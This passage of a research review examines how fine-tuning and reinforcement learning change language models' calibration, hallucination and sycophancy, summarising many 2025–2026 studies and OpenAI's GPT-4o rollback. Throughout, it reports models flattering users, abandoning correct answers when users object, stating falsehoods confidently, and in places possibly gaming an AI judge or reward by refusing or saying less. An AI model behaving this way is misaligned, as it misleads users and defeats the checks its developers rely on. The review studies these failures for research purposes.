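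These figures do not show that Tülu 3 makes more errors overall after training, because many of the confident errors may be wrong guesses that the base model also made with less confidence. The base model's uncertainty about the first token of an answer was equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, which fell to about 7 after RLVR.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues report 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model in different tables. All three counts are far below the 852 they found after RLVR, so confident errors clearly increased, but the factor could be anywhere from 14 to 37.

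Their measure also depends on answer length. In Zephyr, another open model family, SFT seemed to cut confident errors from 186 to 13 because the fine-tuned model had begun to answer in full sentences, where ordinary words such as "the" and "official" pulled the mean probability below 0.95. Tülu 3's answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so this problem hardly affects the comparison.

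To test whether the chat format caused the increase in confident errors, Huang and colleagues gave three finished chat models the questions in the plain format used for base models. About half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase, but these results don't support that for Qwen3-8B or Llama 3 8B. People use these models in the chat format, so they encounter the confident errors whatever the cause.

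Such errors are hard to catch after training. With repeated sampling, 68% of the confident errors came back as the same false answer. Telling Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" whenever it was unsure removed 5.6% of its confident errors, but also about 35% of its right answers.

### Reinforcement learning and calibration

The Tülu 3 figures show when confident errors increased, but each stage changed the training questions as well as the training method. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, instead followed a single RL run in which they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. They rewarded only correct answers and tested the model on the 2024 AIME during training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only the groups in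 which confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

A reward for right answers does nothing to keep a model uncertain. Ma and colleagues prove that, without a term that preserves variety, a model can reach the maximum reward on a question by putting all its probability on one correct rollout. A model that learns to be nearly certain on its training problems is likely to be nearly certain on similar problems that it gets wrong.

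An experiment at Amazon had a different result. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data and tested them on seven sets of questions. The last column below is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one |
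|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO slightly reduced the calibration error here. Xie and colleagues, who argue that RL causes overconfidence, attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without any change in confidence. But on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while the calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Two features of the experiment probably matter more. The starting model had already been through RL, which may have done much of the damage to its calibration. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answer was correct, so the model was trained directly on judging its confidence.

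The starting model's confidence was close to all-or-nothing, which limits its practical use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks a question up whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT copy, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

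The result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems with SFT, RL or distillation from a stronger model. Before the RL copy began to reason, its confidence was misleading. Given one problem it would solve and one it would fail, it was more confident about the first only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for the starting model.

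After the RL copy had finished reasoning, its confidence helped indicate which answers were right. A majority vote among all its answers was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a vote among the most confident tenth. Keeping only the most confident tenth made the SFT and distilled copies less accurate. At least in maths, then, the confidence of a model trained with RL is a better basis for deciding whether to abstain after it has reasoned than before.

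Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding calibration. They argue that in an overconfident model, the update that makes right answers more likely tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method therefore has the model state its confidence after the answer, and trains the confidence tokens separately from the reasoning tokens. The reward for the stated confidence depends on how closely it matches the result, both for the single rollout and for the whole group.

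Across five maths benchmarks, this method reduced calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Two earlier methods that combined accuracy and calibration in one objective were 3.2 and 4.3 points less accurate. RL can therefore improve calibration when calibration is part of the reward, though this result comes from maths, not factual recall.

### False claims inside correct answers

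Rewarding the final answer can also strengthen false beliefs that don't appear in it. Atmakuru and Goyal studied this in six open models. If a model correctly names Mount Everest as the highest mountain but places it in Arizona in its reasoning, GRPO reinforces the claim about Arizona along with the answer.

For each training question that the model answered correctly at least once, Atmakuru and Goyal picked a correct rollout at random and used another language model to find a false claim in the rollout's reasoning. They turned the claim into a multiple-choice question (for example, where Mount Everest is) with the false claim and three plausible alternatives as the options. They then asked the question to checkpoints from before and after the update that had rewarded the claim. As controls, they used false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set.

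After the update, the models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for the controls. The effect appeared in all six models and on both sets of training questions, one about stories the models had recently learned and one about general trivia. It lasted through a second pass over the training data. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, of a size developers commonly use, reduced the effect by only about half a point.

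A five-point change is modest, but it applies to many claims. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. Accuracy on new questions improved during the same training, by about 3 points for trivia and 9 for the stories, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have seen only improvement.

Retracting a claim made almost no difference. In every model, the increase for retracted claims was within 0.2 points of the increase for the others. Developers encourage models to notice and correct their own wrong steps because this is useful in maths, but in factual recall the retracted claim still gets the reward.

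The effect was generally strongest on hard questions, where few rollouts were correct. This fits the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes, since any false claim in a successful rollout gets that weight too.

Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which was the correct answer. After training rewarded a false claim, the models chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often on average. The largest drop, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, was from about 42% to 24%. The controls showed no consistent change.

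They warn that a model which picks a false claim from a list will not necessarily produce it in free text. As a closer check, they measured the probability that each model gave to the false claim itself when it saw the question. This probability also jumped after the update for the rewarded claims but not for the controls. However, the controls also differ from the rewarded claims in that the models never trained on the control questions. False claims from failed rollouts on the same training questions would make a stricter comparison, because GRPO makes those rollouts less likely.

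Developers could penalise false claims in a model's reasoning as well as in its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, using an AI judge to check every claim in both. The model became more faithful to documents it had been given but less accurate on open questions. The researchers suspect that the judge treated tentative or corrected steps as final claims. Checking a short summary of the reasoning instead gave more balanced results and took less computation.

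### Rewards that put abstention above error

Several teams have tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value a for "I don't know". As in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the reward, here (1 + a)/2. With a = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with a = −1 it is zero, so the model should always guess.

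Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared a = 0 with a = −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, without letting it look anything up. The averages were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
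| RL, "I don't know" scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, "I don't know" scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Schulman's argument predicts the SFT result. The model answered every question, and three-quarters of its answers were false. RL with the harsh score for abstention also eliminated "I don't know", and the model gave more right answers and more wrong answers than before training.

The last two rows differ only in the reward for "I don't know". Raising it from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, with wrong answers falling by 57.7 points and right answers by 10. This is the clearest evidence that the reward determines whether RL increases or reduces hallucination.

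The trained Llama model was still wrong on 40% of the questions it chose to answer, down from 62% before training. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. It would have scored higher there by abstaining on every question, so it had not learned to apply the 50% threshold everywhere.

Wei and colleagues also labelled the training questions that the model seemed unable to answer. Before RL, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled it unknown if none was right. During RL, they rewarded "I don't know" on those questions as highly as a correct answer. This didn't help, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

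The result can be sensitive to the value of a. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table compares their results with those of a similar test by Wei and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B could consult retrieved documents. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

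| Score for "I don't know" | Answer if more likely to be right than | Llama 3.1 8B, general facts | Qwen3-4B, medicine | Granite 3.3 2B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58 / 27 / 15 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | – | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 57 / 19 / 24 | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | – | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51 / 16 / 34 | – | – |

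All three models abstained more as the score for abstaining rose. Llama lost little by doing so. Qwen3-4B fared worse with training at a = 0.3, because it had already answered 65% of the questions correctly and 27% wrongly before training. It lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. The medical tests contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little.

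Granite stopped answering altogether at a = 0.3. Before training it was right on about 45% of the questions, well below the 65% threshold, so a model that could not tell its correct answers from its wrong ones would score best by never answering. GRPO also makes it hard for the model to start answering again, because it learns nothing from a group in which every rollout abstains.

In open-ended maths, Granite had the opposite problem. It abstained on only 0.03% of questions before RL, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After RL it never abstained, and it got 66% of questions right and 34% wrong.

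Jha and colleagues then started again with SFT on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After SFT and RL, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Compared with RL alone, wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and right answers fell by 31. Random labels can teach a model to say "I don't know", but they contain no information about which questions to abstain on.

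A very small reward for "I don't know" can be enough to reduce wrong answers when the model sometimes abstains. Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. On the hard benchmark SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% of questions, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Of the questions the trained model attempted, it got 12% right, up from 4% before training and close to the 10% threshold.

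Part of the explanation may be that standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a bonus of 0.1 for abstaining produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1.

On TriviaQA, where the model had the facts more often, right answers rose from 34% to 45% and wrong ones fell from 66% to 29%. In MiMo-7B, the other model trained, wrong answers fell first, within about 40 training steps, and most of the rise in accuracy came later. Models seem to learn to withhold a guess much faster than they learn to recall a fact.

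### Questions that have no answer

A model can also hallucinate by answering an unanswerable question, such as one that defines x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline such questions and name the missing information.

Training began with SFT on 4,600 examples and continued with GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, with another 0.7 if a second language model, acting as judge, agreed that the explanation identified what was missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. A different AI judge scored the explanations in the final test, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned to exploit the judge used in training.

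| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

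The full training raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model also became more accurate on answerable ones. Liang and colleagues present this as preserving its performance, but the last row gives a less favourable comparison. The same model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain lowered this score by about 10 points. Most of the loss came from declining questions that have answers, since the two versions were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted.

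Either SFT or RL alone produced most of the increase in abstention, but the model had to learn from SFT how to explain what was missing before RL had much to reinforce.

This reward does not teach a model to say "I don't know" when a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. On answerable questions, "I don't know" scores one point less than a wrong answer, so this reward discourages abstention more than the usual one, which rewards only right answers. Even a model with no chance of finding the answer should guess unless it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions but also on 36% of answerable ones.

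### Avoiding errors by saying less

In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving things out. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge break each long answer into separate claims and check them against reference documents. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise. To discourage very thin answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 for a lack of detail.

A model can score higher under this reward by giving shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 5 raises its chance of earning the point from 36% to 77%. Even after the full deduction for too little detail, the shorter answer's expected score is 0.57.

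The trained models did write less. For Qwen3-4B, multiplying the number of claims by the share that were true gives the following averages per answer, in the version of the training that also checked a summary of the reasoning:

| Test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
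| Biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Open questions on many subjects (LongFact) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

False claims fell by about 80% or more in all three tests. The model gave more true information than before in the biographies, where most of the original claims were false, but less in the other two tests. On LongFact it dropped about six true claims from each answer to avoid about two false ones. That tradeoff may suit a doctor checking a drug interaction better than a student who wants an overview.

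The percentage of fully accurate answers overstates the improvement because Wang and colleagues counted refusals as fully accurate. By that measure, Qwen3-4B rose from 5% to 44% on the biographies, but human reviewers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. On FACTS Grounding, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the test, so some of the gain there could come from the models learning to satisfy that judge. A different model, with access to web search, checked the biographies and the open questions.

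### How much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning

Wei and colleagues compared two RL runs that differed only in the reward, so any difference in the results can be attributed to it. The effect of RL is much harder to isolate in a finished product, where developers combine it with other training and with tools that check the output. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* separates these contributions for one system. The figures come from Goodfire itself, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

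Its method also addresses the shortage of reliable scorers for long answers. A model's internal activity contains information about whether a claim is true, but that information doesn't always affect what the model writes. Goodfire collected answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B, had a stronger model with web search label the claims in them, and trained small classifiers called probes to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flags a claim as false, Gemma writes a correction or retraction, and further probes score it to produce the reward for RL.

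About 360 training steps with probes cost roughly $2,500, which Goodfire estimates would have paid for three to five steps with a judge that searches the web. The probes read a frozen copy of Gemma during training, so the model being trained could not raise its score by changing its internal activity.

On 999 new prompts, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. About 10 of those 58 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims, and another 12.5 came from correcting or retracting individual claims. The largest part, about 35 points, came from corrections in the middle of an answer, which kept the model from building further false claims on the first one. With the same monitoring and corrections but no RL, the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations.

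## Sycophancy: which training stage causes it

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed people's choices between pairs of answers in an Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Preference training therefore seemed the likely cause, and a later proof showed how RLHF can amplify agreement.

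In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pre-trained models tend to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist then reran part of their test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review this history in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and argue that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy.

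### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the checkpoints of their three model families. In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question and then faces objections that escalate from plain disagreement to a claim of authority, an argument and a citation. The score is how often it abandons a right answer. In the opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT uses personal advice and similar questions, and its score combines how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's premise without challenge.

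| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
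| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the last column shows the model after RLVR. In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint had at least 85% of the final model's score, and preference training raised the score in only four. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

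The 85% figure understates how much later training mattered for opinions, because a neutral model would score 50% on that test, not zero. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end of training, so the SFT checkpoint had about 68% of the final tendency. The largest rise came during RLVR, from 81.8% to 93.5%, which is more than half of the total increase since the base model.

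This rise is surprising, because there is no obvious reason why automatic checks would reward agreement with a user's politics. Yang and colleagues could not trace it to particular training data, because developers release the prompts and rewards for RL stages but not the answers. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose by only 1.5 points during RLVR, and on the other two tests RLVR changed the two models' scores by between −1.1 and +4.1 points. The jump in OLMo 3 comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence about RLVR in general.

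Whether SFT appears to raise or lower sycophancy also depends on the checkpoint used for comparison. SmolLM3's SycEval score was 65.9% in the base model, 24.5% after mid-training (an extra stage on a smaller and better selection of text), and 53.4% after SFT. SFT seems to have reduced the score when compared with the base model, but it more than doubled the score from the mid-training checkpoint.

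Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

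This comparison has two weaknesses. Much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had been through preference training, so SFT may pass on the effects of that training. The comparison also counts preference data as if the model imitated all of it, but DPO trains on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer.

### How neutral-looking data made OLMo 3 give way

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how much that difference can matter. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Six further objections named a specific wrong answer. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave up its right answer:

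| Checkpoint | Objection only | Objection naming a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 after RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 5.3% | 65.7% |

When the user simply objected, OLMo 3 gave in more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and RLVR did not reverse the increase. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 nearly always gave in even before DPO, so the rate could hardly rise.

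The two teams draw opposite conclusions about preference training, but both found that DPO made OLMo 3 give way to objections more often and Tülu 3 less often. The effect therefore depends on the preference data, and Blank and colleagues worked out what was different about OLMo 3's.

In nearly half of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The contrast between a strong model and a weak one is meant to teach the model being trained what makes an answer good. But the large model is also more sycophantic. Under plain objections, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers, while the small one gave up only 0.6%. DPO made OLMo 3 more like the large model and less like the small one, including in sycophancy.

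To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, then repeated the training with the labels swapped. The model gave way about 38% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the swapped ones, though in the second run it also became much worse at answering questions. The text was the same in both runs, so only the direction of the preference can explain the difference. When they trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on pairs from the same two writers, the rate at which it gave way rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas Tülu 3's own preference data had lowered it to 7.0%.

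The problem isn't visible in the individual pairs. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so a check for bias towards agreement would have found the opposite. The theorem on sycophancy treats each prompt separately, so it would predict less agreement on prompts like these and doesn't cover conversations in which users correct facts, which the data hardly contained. Sycophancy stayed about as high after Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible.

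This mechanism needs two outside models to write the answers, so the result does not transfer directly to RLHF.

### Gap, push and flip

All of these tests count changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that this count depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how confident the model was in its initial answer. They separate the two with multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability for each option is easy to read.

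Let p_own be the probability of the model's original answer and p_sug the probability of the answer the user suggests. Then:

gap = ln(p_own / p_sug)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Take two invented models and a question with two options:

| | Own answer / suggested answer, before | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Own answer / suggested answer, after | Flip? |
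|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% / 45% | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 43% / 57% | Yes |
| Model B | 99% / 1% | 4.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 64% / 36% | No |

The user's suggestion shifted Model B eight times as much as Model A, but only Model A changed its answer. A test that counts changed answers would therefore rate A as sycophantic and B as robust.

Yao and colleagues measured all three quantities in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Later training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead of the top answer over the runner-up by 2 to 20. When a suggestion came with the question, it pushed finished models at least as hard as their base models, but changed their answers less often because of this larger lead. A valid correction from a user also needs a larger push to change a firmer model's wrong answer.

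### Deference and giving way

When a prompt includes a claim alongside the question, base models' answers already depend on who makes the claim. A professor's statement shifts their answers more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and a user who insists shifts them more than one who hedges. Yao and colleagues tested ten such comparisons in each lineage on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference went in the same direction in the finished model as in its base model.

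Much of this deference is a response to an answer merely being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds beyond a bare mention, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. Later training raised this to between two and four units in three lineages and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama models. So the order in which models rank sources comes from the base model, but the strength of that ranking depends partly on later training.

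The tendency to give way in conversation develops differently. Yao and colleagues responded to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held firmly. Every later checkpoint gave way more often than its base model at the same level of firmness. Finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

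The change was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint was the most sycophantic and DPO reduced sycophancy, as in the other two studies. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Yao and colleagues ruled out the chat format as the cause by also testing base models in the format of their finished versions.

Naming an alternative answer had a much stronger effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer together with the question, later checkpoints adopted it on 12–52% of the questions whose answers they knew. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61–100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after pre-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would defend a firm answer better than one it held loosely. Qwen2.5 Instruct did defend its firm answers better, and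 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest ones, fewer than its base model did.

The distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Perez and colleagues measured whether models agreed with opinions in the prompt, while others measured whether models gave up their answers afterwards. But the distinction is not clear-cut, because Llama 3.1's base model gave up its answer about half the time when the user named an alternative, however firm that answer had been.

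The base models in Yang and colleagues' SycEval test also abandoned most of their right answers. This may be because SycEval's objections include arguments and citations, which a base model can treat as evidence, while "Are you sure?" contains none. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Which questions a model gives way on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 from within pre-training. Most of the questions were moral, such as whether a narrator was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, objected without naming a verdict, or made a neutral remark.

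Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model changed its verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark. This control is important because, at the end of OLMo 3's first pre-training stage, the model's average chance of changing its verdict after a neutral remark was 46%. A test without the control would count those changes as sycophancy.

In most lineages this kind of yielding was present before post-training, but it appeared at different points. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pre-training stage, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the effect had grown to 59 points. The rise coincided with the introduction of instruction data, which resembles the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect stayed low through pre-training and rose from 10 to 27 points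 at SFT. Modern base models may already have been trained on instructions and answers, so sycophancy in a base model does not show that ordinary text caused it.

The typical change from base model to finished model was 11 points, in either direction. Huang and Cai found higher rates of giving way in base models than Yao and colleagues did, perhaps because a model abandons a verdict that someone else wrote for it more easily than its own answer.

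Models with similar overall rates can still differ greatly on a single question. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut question, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

To find out where these patterns come from, Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions the finished model would yield on, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. In the typical lineage, the base model's pattern reduced the remaining prediction error by only 3%, while the DPO checkpoint's pattern usually reduced it by 78–97%. Later RL left the pattern largely unchanged, except in OLMo 2 32B, where most of the pattern formed during RLVR.

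These results count against the pre-training view's prediction that the same prompts will trigger sycophancy before and after later training. The prediction is more accurate when RL is the only later stage. For five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL, predicting from the base model's pattern removed 33–94% of the remaining error, and the figure was highest for the versions trained on maths and code. The range was lower in the chat format, at 5–76%, but RL alone still seems to have preserved more of the original pattern than SFT and DPO did.

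An auditor can use a model's DPO checkpoint to predict which questions the final model will be most sensitive to pressure on. Huang and Cai identified the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive. A list predicted from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from another model with the same base and 20% for a random list.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

The companies behind the most widely used models do not release their checkpoints, so the evidence about these models comes from the companies' own accounts. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people,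 validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with RL on a mixture of reward signals, and this one added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the new signal.

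OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so they partly relied on the same signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

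The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score in the reward when training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, the fast model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. Because the comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, the improvement goes beyond recovery from the April update.

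OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) adds that the team trained on examples that would normally lead to over-agreement, and acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Such a drop in satisfaction would be expected if users partly reward agreement.

The two episodes fit the view that RL strengthens whatever behavior its reward favors, but each is a comparison of whole releases, which differ in much besides the reward. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that scored the tests was independent of the one used in training, and it does not report separately how often GPT-5 abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

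They are also more than a year old. Measurements from 2026 cover smaller, open models and are less encouraging. Blank and colleagues tested ten finished models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. When the user objected without naming another answer, the models gave up 0.6% to 46% of their right answers. When the user named a wrong answer, they gave up 50% to 98%, on questions easy enough for every model to get right. However, the models had to answer with only a letter, and they may resist better when they can reason first. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 17 models by Jiseung Hong and colleagues in which training for reasoning strengthened resistance to pressure.

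### What reinforcement learning has reduced

The best evidence that RL can reduce sycophancy concerns flattery and over-agreement in everyday conversation. OpenAI measured this behaviour, penalised it during RL and reported a large reduction. The same kind of training can also increase it when the reward gives more weight to users' approval, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

Models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects has proved more persistent. In both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, RLVR changed how often this happened by less than two percentage points when the user simply objected. Both models still gave way most of the time after RLVR when the user named a wrong answer. Agreement with users' opinions did not fall during RLVR in either model and rose sharply in OLMo 3. In personal advice, the tendency to validate users grew mainly during SFT, and RLVR barely affected it.

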